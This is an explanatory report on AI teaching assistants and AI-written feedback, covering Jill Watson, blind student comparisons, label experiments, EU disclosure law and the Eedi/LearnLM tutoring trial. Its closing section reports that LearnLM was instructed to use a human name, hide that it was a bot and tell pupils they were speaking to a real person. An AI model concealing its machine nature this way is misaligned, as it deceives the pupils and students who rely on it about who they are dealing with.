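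In autumn 2023 Goel's team also ran a randomized experiment in an online AI class of more than 600 students. Some sections could use Jill Watson and others couldn't, though everyone could use ChatGPT. Students with access to Jill gave higher ratings for the course's design and organisation, one part of "teaching presence", and reported more "social presence", a sense of connection with classmates and the teacher. The team found no reliable difference in how well students felt the course was taught and guided, or in "cognitive presence", roughly how far they thought things through for themselves.

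Students who had Jill got slightly better grades. About 66 percent earned an A and 3 percent a C, compared with 62 and 7 percent of the others. Goel calls the differences "large enough to be intriguing but small enough to be cautious", which is about right. If each group had 300 students, the margin of error on the gap in A grades would be about 8 points either way, twice the gap itself. The gap in C grades would be slightly larger than its margin. Both groups kept their human assistants, so the experiment measured the effect of adding Jill and can't show what would happen if a university removed the people.

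Students now have to open the program themselves, so they can ignore it. Maiti and Goel (2024), in *How Do Students Interact with an LLM-powered Virtual Teaching Assistant*, counted its users in three classes in spring 2024. About a third of the 223 students in the AI course used it at least once, as did just over half of a cognitive science class. In an English class at a technical college, 15 percent tried it and nobody used it more than five times. The first Jill reached everyone who read the forum, including any students who would not have chosen to ask a machine.

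### The duty to tell

European law now limits this kind of experiment. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, an amending law passed in July 2026, delayed other parts of the Act. The largest delay moves the stricter rules for high-risk systems, including some used in education, to December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Omnibus also gave older systems more time to meet Article 50's requirement to mark the content they generate, but this extra time does not extend to systems that talk to people, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial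 Intelligence* from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

In the wording that Pinsent Masons quote, providers need not tell people they are dealing with an AI if this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances. The Commission reads this exception narrowly, according to William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, and its examples of systems that must identify themselves include chatbots and voice assistants. TrustArc add that providers must give special consideration to children, which is also relevant to the argument that friendly robots deceive them.

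The exception depends on whether people can detect the machine, so the Georgia Tech votes are a good test of it. The students in autumn 2016 knew about AI, knew that some of their assistants might be machines, and had a whole term to find them. Only about half named Stacy and 16 percent named Ian, so it would be hard to argue that either was obviously a machine. Goel's general warning probably wouldn't satisfy Article 50 either, because a student who learns that some of 15 assistants may be computers still doesn't know whether the one replying to her is.

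A university that builds its own assistant still has this duty, since the provider's obligations extend to in-house chatbots, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026), applies the Act to providers outside the EU who put a system into service there. An American university that offered an unlabelled assistant to students in the EU could therefore be breaking the law. The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, but a university would struggle to claim this exemption for a program that also answered a real class's questions.

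American law has been narrower. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids hiding a bot's identity to sell something or influence a vote, so it does not cover a teaching assistant that explains deadlines.

Even the EU's disclosure rule may not cover every case in which a program replaces a teacher unnoticed. Article 50 of the AI Act applies to systems that interact directly with people. Until March 2016, human assistants checked Jill's answers and passed them on to the class. A school that worked this way might never have to tell students that a program had chosen the words.

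## Students guessing who wrote their feedback: blind comparisons at universities

Jill Watson mostly answered short factual questions, and it could stay silent when it wasn't sure. Feedback on a student's own work is harder to fake. The writer has to read the work, find what is wrong and suggest what to do next, and the student usually knows the work well enough to notice a comment that misses the point. Since 2024, several research groups have shown university students comments on their own assignments, some written by teachers and some by language models, and asked for their opinions before revealing who wrote which.

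### Two comments on the same piece of work

The largest of these studies took place at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. *AI or Human?* (Nazaretsky, Mejia and colleagues, 2024) reported on 457 students from a range of programmes and levels, and the journal version, *Who Gives Feedback Matters* (Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain and Swamy, 2025), covers 472. Each student rated two comments on the same piece of coursework, one from the course's teaching staff and one from a language model. The researchers then asked the student which was which, revealed the answer and had the student rate both again.

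The researchers gave the model the assignment, the student's answer and the correct solution, and told it to act as an excellent instructor and keep to a set number of lines. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Nazaretsky et al. (2025)*, they kept this prompt generic on purpose, to imitate a teaching assistant untrained in writing prompts.

EPFL's *Students seem to prefer teacher feedback over AI feedback* (2024) reports that 274 of the 457 students, or 60 percent, matched the comments to their authors. Guessing alone would give 50 percent. Luck would produce a score this high less than once in 10,000 such studies, so some students could tell. But the result is also what one would see if a fifth of the students recognised the machine for certain and everyone else flipped a coin. When two texts appear side by side, the d′ measure from the Georgia Tech votes becomes

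d′ = √2 × z(share correct)

which gives about 0.36 here, hardly better than the 0.3 that students managed against Ian Braun.

Students recognised machine-written feedback more easily on coding projects than on short logic proofs. A short proof either works or fails at a particular step, so a person and a program will probably write similar short comments about it. A project gives them more to comment on, which leaves more room for a recognisable style. The 60 percent figure therefore depends on which courses took part.

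Students who guessed wrong also tended to rate the AI comment higher, while those who guessed right preferred the human one. Glessmer (2025), in *Currently reading Nazaretsky et al. (2026) on "Who Gives Feedback Matters"*, explains that most students credited the better comment to the teacher. A student who does this will be right whenever he prefers the teacher's comment, even if he notices nothing machine-like in the other. Some of the 274 correct answers were probably reached this way, which would make the true rate of recognition even lower.

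### The same words after the answer

Before students learned who wrote the two comments, they saw no difference in quality or friendliness, according to Tanja Käser, who heads the EPFL laboratory. Afterwards, they rated the AI comment lower or the human one higher. The clearest drop was in genuineness, which the researchers measured by asking how strongly students associated a comment with the words "authentic" and "sincere". Students also considered AI a significantly less credible source. These patterns held across levels of study, genders and subjects. *GenAI or Teacher?*, a conference paper from April 2026, found the same shift among 73 university students.

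The comments had not changed, so the new ratings reflect what students think of the source. Marking down a comment's genuineness may be reasonable, because sincerity depends on the writer as well as the text. If a comment expresses enjoyment of an argument that nobody enjoyed, a student who finds this out has learned something relevant. Marking down its accuracy for the same reason is harder to defend. The size of the shift is also uncertain, because students who rate two comments, learn who wrote them and then rate them again can easily guess what the researchers are looking for.

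In a follow-up, *Can students judge like experts?*, Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser (2026) checked students' opinions against an expert standard. They scored 979 human and AI comments using a rubric that covered whether each described the current state of the work, gave next steps for the task, advised on strategy and on managing one's own learning, and offered praise, along with errors and ambiguity. The human and AI comments were of comparable quality, and both were weak on strategy and self-management. Students' evaluations depended largely on how credible they found the source.

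Glessmer also notes that students recognised poor feedback from humans but were less critical of poor feedback from AI. This is compatible with the bias against AI, because a student who takes half a point off every AI comment, good or bad, would discount a model's sound advice and still fail to catch its mistakes. Tanya Nazaretsky, the lead author, worries that students who distrust a comment are less likely to act on it. The EPFL studies measured ratings, so they can't show whether this happened.

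### Undergraduates who preferred the machine's comments

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students*, repeated the EPFL procedure with 91 psychology students at a British university and analysed data from 82 of them. The students had answered a homework question on chi-square tests or factor analysis in two statistics courses. Each saw three short comments on their own answer: one written by a teaching assistant, one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one "co-produced" by both. For the co-produced comments, Claude was invited to improve the teaching assistant's comment or leave it alone, and it changed every one.

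| Average rating, 1 to 5 | AI | Co-produced | Teaching assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, source hidden | 4.12 | 4.03 | 3.17 |
| Useful, source known | 4.03 | 3.99 | 3.25 |
| Genuine, source hidden | 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.19 |
| Genuine, source known | 3.67 | 3.84 | 3.32 |
| Credible source (asked only after the reveal) | 3.28 | 4.04 | 4.18 |

The students liked the teaching assistants' comments least, both before and after learning who wrote them. This is the opposite of the EPFL result, although the prompts were nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues suspect the teaching assistants' workload explains the difference, since each marked about 30 students' work a week. Students' preference for human feedback may depend a good deal on how much time people have to write it.

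Learning the source reliably changed only one rating, the genuineness of the AI comment, which fell. Ratings of the other two comments barely moved between the two rounds, so rating twice can't explain the drop. Students also considered teaching assistants much more trustworthy, reliable and ethical than AI, by about 1.2 SD, even though they had just read a comment from each and found the AI's more useful. They seem to have answered from a general view of people and machines, much as one would expect from the EPFL follow-up.

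Students thought no less of the co-produced comments after learning that a model had rewritten them. Perhaps knowing that a person had read their work was enough. Interviews in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) are consistent with this. Students found it hard to tell AI-assisted feedback from ordinary feedback, and wanted a human to oversee it. This is encouraging for universities that want to use AI without putting students off, though "co-produced" could describe comments an assistant had worked on line by line or comments that took only the click of a button.

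Before the reveal, students had to say which comment was the AI's and which was co-produced. Of the 82 students, 32 (39 percent) identified the AI comment. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with EPFL's 60 percent and suggest that a third comment overloaded the students. The third comment also made a correct guess less likely. A student assigning the three labels at random would identify the AI comment a third of the time, so 39 percent of 82 students is well within the range of luck. Random labelling would also leave half the students wrong about both comments, and 41 were. However, 23 students got everything right, compared with about 14 expected by luck, which is a sign of real detection.

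Years of using AI for study predicted who recognised the AI comment (p = .028), while general AI use, age, gender, course and trust in AI did not. Students who often ask a chatbot about their coursework may learn to recognise how it writes about it. Still, with six unrelated predictors, there is roughly a one in six chance that at least one would look this strong by accident, and the average student had used AI for study for less than a year and a half. Students who had used AI longer for study rated all three sources as more credible, while those who had used it longer in general rated them as less credible.

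### Which students could tell, and from what

*A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (Liu, Simion and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest figures on false alarms. Students in three computing courses at a North American university rated three unlabelled comments on their own technical writing, one from GPT-4, one from a small Llama model that can run on a laptop, and one from a teaching assistant or instructor. They then marked each comment as AI or human, knowing only that many, one or none might be machine-made.

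| Course | Called GPT-4's comment AI | Called Llama's comment AI | Called the human's comment AI | d′ for GPT-4 | d′ for Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory programming (176 students) | 35% | 53% | 29% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Operating systems, third year (80 students) | 51% | 76% | 19% | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that students could generally tell AI feedback from human feedback, with an overall accuracy of 70 percent in the operating systems course. But two of every three comments came from a model, so anyone who called everything AI would have scored 67 percent. A better test is to compare how often students labeled model comments and human comments as AI. The beginners called GPT-4's comments AI only slightly more often than they did their teaching assistants' comments, while the third-year students did noticeably better, especially against the small model. Knowing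 more about the subject may have helped them see when a comment was generic.

Most of the beginners also preferred the AI comments, with 55 percent choosing Llama's as their favourite, 30 percent GPT-4's and only 15 percent the teaching assistant's. The teaching assistants had tight marking deadlines and wrote brief summaries, while several students said they found longer, more detailed comments more useful.

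In the third course, on writing about AI, all seven students who responded identified all three sources correctly and preferred the instructor's comment. The instructor had spent about 20 minutes on each report and quoted from it by page number. The class had only 13 students, and they knew the instructor. Seven volunteers are weak evidence, but this course resembles a school more than the other two do, because pupils usually know how their teacher talks.

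Rüdian, Podelo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback on Feedback*, gave each student a single comment, which is closer to ordinary practice. Thirty-two student teachers in Berlin each wrote a reflection on a poem by Yoko Tawada. Half received feedback from their teacher and half from a Llama model, which had been given ten earlier essays and the teacher's comments on them as examples. In a questionnaire, the students were then told that half the class had received automatic feedback and asked who had written theirs. Ten were unsure, and 13 of the 22 who guessed were right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in four.

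The students' reasons for their guesses are more informative than their score. Four clues appeared only in correct guesses: excessive praise, invented content, the teacher's mention of shared experiences, and how long the feedback took to arrive. Writing style was the most common clue, but it misled many of the students who relied on it. Five of the 16 students who received automatic feedback complained that it repeated their own essay, and nobody made this complaint about the teacher's feedback. So some students noticed a fault typical of the model but did not necessarily conclude that a model had written the feedback.

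When Rüdian and colleagues asked all 32 students to imagine that their feedback was automatic, 20 said it would be worth less to them, and 14 mentioned the lack of interest or appreciation from the teacher. Half of these students had actually received their feedback from the teacher. Their answers describe how they expected to feel, which is weaker evidence than a rating given after learning who really wrote the feedback.

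A determined developer could remove many of the stylistic clues. In *Passing the Turing Test* (2025), a preprint from Eindhoven University of Technology, 100 participants judged whether an instructor or an AI model had written feedback texts. They recognised most of the feedback from a model that had only received a prompt, but did no better than chance on feedback from a Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further on examples. EPFL's 60 percent is therefore weak evidence of how students would do against a system that a university had trained to sound like its own staff.

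### A difference in students' marks

Students may notice weaker feedback, or do worse because of it, without forming any view about who wrote it. In *Assessing student perceptions and use of instructor versus AI-generated feedback*, Er, Akcapinar and colleagues randomly assigned students in a Java programming course to receive feedback from either an instructor or an AI model. Both followed the same marking rubric, and the students then used the comments to improve their programs. Students who received the instructor's feedback rated it significantly more useful than the other group rated the AI's. They also rated it fairer, more encouraging and better for their development, but these differences could be due to chance. Their lab scores also improved more, after adjustment for prior knowledge.

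The scores make this study valuable because a student's opinion of AI can't directly raise or lower a mark for working code. That opinion could still affect the mark indirectly if students who knew or suspected that a program had written their comments put less effort into revising. Zhang and colleagues did not ask their students to redo the statistics question, so the students' ratings can't show whether the comments they found most useful would also have led to the best second attempts.

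Even with random assignment, the instructor's comments differed from the model's in content as well as origin, so a gap could come from either. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) raises this problem about this whole line of research. Some researchers avoid it by attaching different labels to the same feedback.

### Forty-one earlier comparisons

*How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of separate studies, in this case 41 studies with 4,813 students. A positive effect size means the result favours AI.

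| Outcome | Average difference (SD) | Margin of error (95%) | Range expected for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance after feedback | 0.25 | −0.11 to 0.60 | −0.87 to 1.37 |
| Improvement from a first test to a second | 0.36 | −0.37 to 1.1 | −2.21 to 2.93 |
| Students' opinion of the feedback | −0.20 | −0.67 to 0.27 | −1.56 to 1.16 |

None of the averages differs reliably from zero, but the last column matters more to anyone deciding whether to replace a marker. On improvement, the next study could plausibly find that AI feedback is much worse than a person's, or much better. Kaliisa and colleagues estimate that 94 percent of the variation in the improvement results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, and they warn against reading the averages as proof that the two kinds of feedback are equivalent.

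The averages are also fragile. When the researchers removed two outlying studies, AI's advantage on performance fell to 0.19 SD but became statistically significant. In the studies of improvement, AI did better than teachers by 0.72 SD and worse than fellow students by 0.82 SD, though neither figure is reliable by itself. Kaliisa and colleagues take this to mean that teachers give better feedback than fellow students. By their own sign convention, however, the figures favour fellow students, which is hard to believe and probably reflects which studies fell into each group.

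Only five of the 41 studies used generative AI, while twenty used rule-based programs such as grammar checkers. The researchers searched for studies in January 2024, before any of the university experiments described above had appeared. Thirty-three of the articles were about language and writing, where a program can correct verb endings and misuses of "a" and "the" without understanding the essay. Students' opinions of AI feedback improved in later studies by about 0.09 SD a year, so an average over old and new tools may understate how highly students rate the current ones.

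School pupils are nearly absent from this research, with only four of the 39 articles on language, science, technology or the arts set in schools. Kaliisa and colleagues also point out that the studies seldom measured whether feedback built students' confidence or made them feel safe enough to risk a mistake. These effects matter more for a child who is close to giving up on mathematics than for an undergraduate who has chosen to study it. In the blind university comparisons, students handed in finished work and received written comments. They couldn't ask what a comment meant and had no chance to show whether they had understood it, whereas a teacher beside them could have asked them to try the next line.

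## One human tutor presented as both human and AI: what the label alone changes

The university comparisons did not show how much of students' preference for a comment came from its wording and how much from its supposed author. Nazaretsky and colleagues came closest to separating the two by having students rate the same comments again after learning who wrote them. Keeping the same tutor and changing only whether students are told it is a human or an AI separates them more cleanly.

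Let R(tutor, label) be the average rating students give a tutor under a given label. The gap between a human tutor and a machine, both honestly labelled, is

R(human, "human") − R(AI, "AI") = L + C

L = R(human, "human") − R(human, "AI")

C = R(human, "AI") − R(AI, "AI")

Students' results can depend on both a tutor's label and what the tutor writes. If the same person teaches under both labels, only the label differs, so any difference in results comes from what students believe about the tutor. That difference also estimates how much worse results would be with a machine that taught as well as a good human tutor, once students knew it was a machine.

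*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), by three researchers at California Polytechnic State University, reports an attempt to measure L in live tutoring. The Wizard of Oz study included 27 students from the university's first two programming courses. Each student had two text sessions of about half an hour. The researchers told students that one tutor was human and the other was AI, but one researcher with college teaching experience played both.

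### How one person played two tutors

The students read short pieces of Python code and described in plain English what each one did. Their courses don't teach this skill, so they had something to learn from the tutor. Some students met the "AI" first and others the "human". People type more slowly than chatbots reply, which could have exposed the trick, so the researchers told students that the AI's answers were delayed on purpose to give them time to think.

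The tutor followed a protocol with ready-made phrases for common situations. If a description was ambiguous, the tutor might first ask how someone could deliberately misread it, and point out the gap only if the student was still stuck. The tutor praised students who needed no hints and let them choose how hard the next problem should be. When the protocol didn't cover something a student wrote, the tutor improvised.

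For the first ten students, the tutor used separate accounts called "AI Tutor" and "Human Tutor" and greeted students in character. The researcher acting as the tutor then worried that knowing the label might affect the teaching, so from the eleventh student on, both sessions used one account called "Tutor" and neutral greetings. The researcher also no longer knew which tutor the student expected.

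To check whether this change had affected the tutor's language, the team searched the chat logs for supportive tactics and for jokes, emojis and other informal touches. They found no reliable difference between the earlier and later sessions (p = .79). The differences between the two labels in number of messages, message length and session length also didn't change reliably (p = .15, .71 and .13).

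These checks are only moderately reassuring. With ten students before the change and 17 after it, they could easily miss a real shift. The language check also compared earlier sessions with later ones, when a more direct test would compare how the tutor wrote as the "human" and as the "AI". The published ratings pool all 27 students, so more than a third come from sessions in which the tutor knew the label.

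### The ratings

The questionnaires drew on Self-Determination Theory, developed by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci. The theory holds that people are more motivated to do an activity for its own sake when it satisfies three needs: autonomy (the sense that your actions are your own), competence (the sense that you are getting better at something) and relatedness. A tutor can support autonomy by offering choices and asking how a student sees the problem before suggesting another way.

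After each session, students rated statements such as "I feel understood by the tutor" from 0 to 6, and the researchers added up the answers for each topic.

| Topic | Highest possible score | Median, "human" | Median, "AI" | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy support | 36 | 29 | 27 | .079 |
| Competence | 12 | 10 | 10 | .805 |
| Relatedness | 24 | 19 | 16 | .038 |
| Enjoyment | 12 | 11 | 10 | .048 |

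The "human" had the higher median on every topic except competence, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers used a threshold of .0125, the usual .05 divided by four, because four tests at .05 would produce at least one false positive nearly one time in five.

It is still plausible that the label affected relatedness, but the study was too small to confirm it. If the true effect is as large as the one observed, a study of 27 students had only about a one in three chance of meeting the stricter threshold. About 70 students would have raised the chance to 80 percent.

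On relatedness, the gaps between the two labels were largest for "I really liked the tutor" and "The tutor cares about me". On autonomy support, the gap was largest for feeling understood. Students felt equally competent under both labels, as one would expect if the help was equally good.

### Care, pressure and how students wrote

The interviews support this reading. Thirteen students said the two tutors' feedback felt similar, and one said the tutors would have been indistinguishable without the labels. But eleven questioned whether an AI could really connect with them or care. One of them, who had read "haha" in a message from the "AI", objected that it wasn't actually laughing. Another preferred a person who "has got my back" to a bot that simulated that support.

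The human label also had a drawback. Five students felt more pressure or anxiety with the "human" tutor. One felt free to make mistakes with the AI because they didn't expect it to judge them, and another held back from sending the human too many questions. The pressure helped some students, who tried harder when they thought a person was there. A shy student might therefore get more help from a machine even while feeling less cared for.

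Some students also said they wrote differently to each tutor, although 14 noticed no difference. Nine were chattier with the "human". Eight kept their messages to the "AI" direct and specific, and seven spelled things out for it because they expected a person to infer more. Three instead relied on the "AI" to sort out their half-formed thoughts. These habits could affect learning, because a tutor can correct only the reasoning a student reveals, and putting a question into words is useful practice. The study didn't measure learning, so it can't show which habit helped.

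The study has other limitations. Nine students said one session may have gone better because of the problems they happened to get. The researcher who played the tutor also analysed the interviews. Nobody asked students whether they believed the labels, although several thought the "human" sounded like a machine, partly because of its careful punctuation. If some students concluded that both tutors were AI, the study would understate the effect of the label.

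### Essay comments and praise from a "computer"

A much larger experiment tested false labels on graded coursework long before language models. Lipnevich and Smith (2008), in *Response to Assessment Feedback*, had 464 psychology students write an exam essay and revise it a week later. Some students got no detailed comments, some got comments they thought came from their instructor, and some got comments they thought came from a computer. Both sets of comments actually combined a marking program's output with remarks on content that the instructor and an experimenter had prepared. Half of each group also saw a grade for the first draft.

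| Average score on the revised essay | No grade shown | Grade shown |
|---|---|---|
| No detailed comments | 74.7 | 75.4 |
| Comments from the "computer" | 80.9 | 80.4 |
| Comments from the "instructor" | 82.7 | 79.6 |

Detailed comments helped whether they were labelled as the instructor's or the computer's, and overall the label made no reliable difference. But a grade supposedly from the instructor seemed to undo some of the benefit, while one supposedly from the computer hardly mattered. Students still rated comments as more accurate and more helpful when they were labelled as the instructor's, by about half a standard deviation on each.

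Two weeks later, the same researchers discussed the feedback with 49 of the students in six groups (Lipnevich and Smith, 2009, *I really need feedback to learn*). Students in both "computer" groups complained that some suggestions didn't apply to their essays, but the "instructor" groups, who had received essentially the same suggestions, did not. One student with a low mark, though, was relieved that the professor hadn't read the essay, much like the California students who felt safer making mistakes with an AI.

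Other researchers often cite another finding from the groups, that students discount praise from a machine. Students who thought a computer had praised them called the praise "dry" and "meaningless" and assumed everyone had got the same sentence. A student praised by the "instructor" felt that he really knew her, and she wanted to do even better.

This evidence is thin because only eight of the 49 students had received praise under the computer label, and the wording also differed between labels. The instructor's praise used the student's first name and an exclamation mark, while the computer's added that "the data indicate" room for improvement. Both were stock sentences that depended only on the grade, so the students who dismissed the computer's praise as generic were right, and the student who felt that her professor knew her had been deceived.

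Praise also made no overall difference to the revised essays, and students who received it reported slightly lower motivation than those who didn't. Reactions varied more in California, where the tutor used the same stock of encouragement under both labels. Some students found the AI's praise artificial, but one said being told "nice thinking" gave them more motivation to keep going.

### Trust and empathy

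Experiments on trust appear to contradict each other. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Abendschein and colleagues (2024) found that people considered a grader more competent, trustworthy and well-meaning when they thought it was human. In *Embracing LLM Feedback*, Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus (2024) showed 169 German student teachers a screenshot of feedback on an argumentative text, supposedly from either an educator or a language model, and concluded that the student teachers trusted the model more. They had reached the same conclusion in a 2023 study.

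However, the 2024 result may be the wrong way round. Participants rated the source on scales between opposites, such as from 1 for "professional" to 7 for "unprofessional". On expertise, the model averaged 3.34 and the educator 2.19 when participants had no further information. Unless the researchers reversed the scores, which the article doesn't mention, participants rated the educator as more expert. Participants who felt better about the feedback also had lower "trust" scores, which makes sense if a high score means distrust. If so, the two experiments agree.

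Whichever way the scale runs, a short description of the educator's or the model's competence shrank the gap in perceived expertise from 0.94 SD to 0.28 SD. Without the description, student teachers rated the educator's feedback about one point fairer than the model's on a ten-point scale, but with it that gap disappeared. More than 60 percent of those who began the questionnaire did not finish it, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

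The findings on empathy are more consistent. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) found that people rated identical messages as less empathic when a label attributed them to AI. Related experiments, which the California researchers also cite, suggest that even without a label, a message feels less supportive if the reader suspects that AI was involved.

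### When students don't believe the label

Most experiments assign a label and assume that people accept it. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) points out that researchers know much less about the beliefs students form on their own. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) gives a good reason to study those beliefs. In that experiment, 148 adults worked through a four-part online tutorial on making pictures with code. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback from the same instructions, so the tutor was always an AI rather than always a human. One group waited five seconds for feedback labelled as AI, another waited a minute for feedback with the same label, and a third waited a minute for feedback labelled as coming from a human teaching assistant.

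Of the 50 people in the "human" group, 23 said at the end that they had not believed their tutor was human. The other 27, including three who were unsure, spent an average of 948 seconds on each part of the tutorial, compared with 741 for people who had waited just as long for feedback labelled AI. The difference was 0.61 SD (p = .013), which missed the stricter threshold of .01 that Morris and Maes had set in advance. The 23 who disbelieved the label wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who had been told the truth, and 26 percent of them said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7 to 10 percent in the other groups.

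The study randomly assigned the label but not whether people believed it, so it doesn't establish that a believable human motivates students and an unbelievable one puts them off. Someone who was already bored may have skimmed the feedback, written little and then reported doubts. Morris and Maes found no pre-existing differences between believers and disbelievers in age, coding experience or attitudes to AI, but they didn't measure diligence.

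Random assignment does protect the comparison between everyone given the human label and everyone given the AI label after the same wait. The reported effect sizes imply that disbelievers spent roughly 510 seconds on each part, which would put the whole "human" group at about 745 seconds, compared with 741 for the AI group. On average, then, the label made almost no difference to the time people spent.

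People who got the AI's feedback after a minute wrote programs that were 0.55 SD more complex than those of people who got it after five seconds, perhaps because the pause gave them time to think. A researcher comparing an instant chatbot with a slow human tutor could easily mistake this effect of the delay for an effect of the human.

### A machine that teaches in the same words

These experiments suggest that a machine could say exactly what a good tutor says and still feel different to students who know it is a machine. The difference should be largest in whether they feel cared for, and much smaller in how useful they find the help. Any effect on achievement is harder to find, since essay scores and average time on the coding tutorial were about the same under both labels. However, neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether students who feel less cared for eventually stop trying.

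The California study was small enough that its gap in relatedness could be due to chance, and the gap is fairly believable only because it agrees with the work on empathy. The gap might be larger in a school. The "human" tutor in California was a stranger whom students met for half an hour in a chat window, so the label gave them little reason to expect a close relationship. A pupil whose teacher has known her since September would lose more if a machine replaced that teacher. On the other hand, people who grow up talking to chatbots may stop expecting warmth from a tutor, or may start to accept it from a machine.

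Morris and Maes note that instructors already use language models to draft feedback that they send under their own names, and that students who suspect this may lose any motivation they got from thinking a person had read their work. They suggest that an honest AI label is safer when students can't be sure a human is involved.

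## AI writing the tutor's messages in school mathematics: the Eedi and Google trial

In 2025 Google and Eedi, a London company that runs a mathematics website for schools, ran an experiment in which tutors sent a language model's drafts under their own names. When a pupil got a question wrong, LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini with extra training in how to teach, drafted the messages that a tutor would normally write. A qualified teacher read each draft and could send it, change it or write something else.

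### From a wrong answer to a chat

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a seven-week trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. The pupils already used Eedi in class for an hour a week. Its questions are multiple choice with four options, and Eedi's designers have matched each wrong option to a particular misconception, so a wrong answer can reveal the mistake behind it. One question asks for the value of 2r² − 4r when r is −2. The answer is 16, but pupils get 0 if they forget that subtracting a negative number means adding.

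The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to written hints and 74 to typed chat. Pupils received this help when they got the first question on a topic wrong. For each chat session, the software randomly chose either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The same 17 teachers tutored alone and supervised LearnLM, often on the same day, and the pupil's screen looked the same either way. After the help, pupils tried the question again, and those who still got it wrong had two attempts at a new question on the same topic. Pupils then moved to the next topic, which built on the last one.

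### Level on the same topic, perhaps ahead on the next

The ranges in brackets are 95 percent credible intervals. Given the researchers' statistical model, each range has a 95 percent chance of containing the true figure.

| Percentage of pupils who... | LearnLM, supervised | Human tutor | Written hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next try | 93.0 (90.4 to 95.3) | 91.2 (88.5 to 93.6) | 65.4 (63.8 to 66.9) |
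| Got any later question on the topic right | 95.4 (93.1 to 97.1) | 94.9 (92.6 to 96.8) | 86.8 (85.7 to 88.0) |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 66.2 (61.1 to 71.2) | 60.7 (55.8 to 65.4) | 56.2 (54.2 to 58.2) |

Pupils who chatted with a tutor did much better on the original topic than pupils given hints, and it made little difference whether LearnLM or a human had drafted the messages. But the chat pupils were answering minutes after a tutor had talked them through the same mistake. Their advantage may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers counted a chat that a pupil cancelled before the first message as a hint, which moved some impatient pupils into the hint results. This shouldn't affect the comparison between LearnLM and human tutors, since pupils who cancelled couldn't know which they would have got.

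A question on the next topic is a harder test because nobody had helped pupils with it. After a LearnLM session, pupils did nearly as well on it as those who had needed no help on the previous topic, 69.0 percent of whom got it right. Pupils tutored by LearnLM scored 5.5 percentage points higher than those tutored by humans, with an interval of −1.4 to +12.4. The LearnLM Team estimates a 93.6 percent probability that LearnLM was better. A conventional test on the same figures would give a p-value of about .12, which most researchers would not count as a reliable difference. Eedi nevertheless announced that AI tutoring with a human in the loop outperforms human-only support.

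The figures for the next topic also leave out pupils who didn't reach it the same day. They cover 75 percent of the human tutors' sessions and 70 percent of LearnLM's. Some sessions are missing only because their topic was the last in its set of five. But if LearnLM's chats left slower pupils no time to start the next topic, its average would look better than it should.

Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, has a plausible explanation for LearnLM's lead, if it is real. According to Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, she thinks the experienced teachers spotted a misconception and fixed it as fast as they could, while LearnLM was instructed to ask questions and made pupils find the mistake themselves. One teacher told the researchers that her main goal had been to identify the misconception herself, and that LearnLM's drafts prompted her to ask pupils why they chose their answer. If teachers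 also started asking this in the chats they ran alone, the trial would understate LearnLM's lead.

### What the teachers changed

The teachers sent 74.4 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4 percent counting those with edits of one or two characters, which almost always removed or swapped an emoji. A later check found nothing harmful and only five factual or language errors. In one of the five, a draft to a British pupil contained the Chinese word for "triangle", which could have suggested to the pupil that an AI wrote the message, but the teacher deleted it.

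These percentages are per message. A typical session had about eight turns, so teachers changed roughly two messages per session. Unless the edits were concentrated in a few bad sessions, most pupils never had a chat in which all of LearnLM's messages were sent unedited.

About 44 percent of the edits changed the pace, usually to let a pupil move on. LearnLM would ask for the reasoning behind a correct answer when the pupil wanted to finish. One teacher imitated the typical response: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" This happened partly because LearnLM was instructed to let pupils go when they asked, but was also allowed to question them further about a correct answer in case they had guessed.

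Another third of the edits made a message clearer or better suited to the question. About a fifth changed the tone, often to sound more personal. One teacher liked to greet a pupil she had already helped twice ("Oh Sarah, it's you again"), but LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions. A human tutor who recognises Sarah offers her some of the relatedness that students in the California study doubted an AI could give, and in this trial teachers could add it by editing the messages.

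One of the five teachers the researchers interviewed also said that LearnLM's frequent use of emojis "comes across as a bit fake" and that pupils picked up on it. She didn't say whether any pupil had concluded that a machine was writing. The emojis were partly due to LearnLM's instructions, as the examples in the paper ask for "a creative variety of emojis".

### Nobody asked the pupils to guess

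Eedi's instructions to LearnLM were designed to hide that it was a machine. They gave it a human first name ("Claire" in the example), told it not to let pupils know it was a bot, and asked for short, one-line messages in British English. One sample reply to rude pupils reminded them that "you are speaking to a real person". This was partly true during the trial because a teacher was reading every message, but it would be a lie if no teacher were involved.

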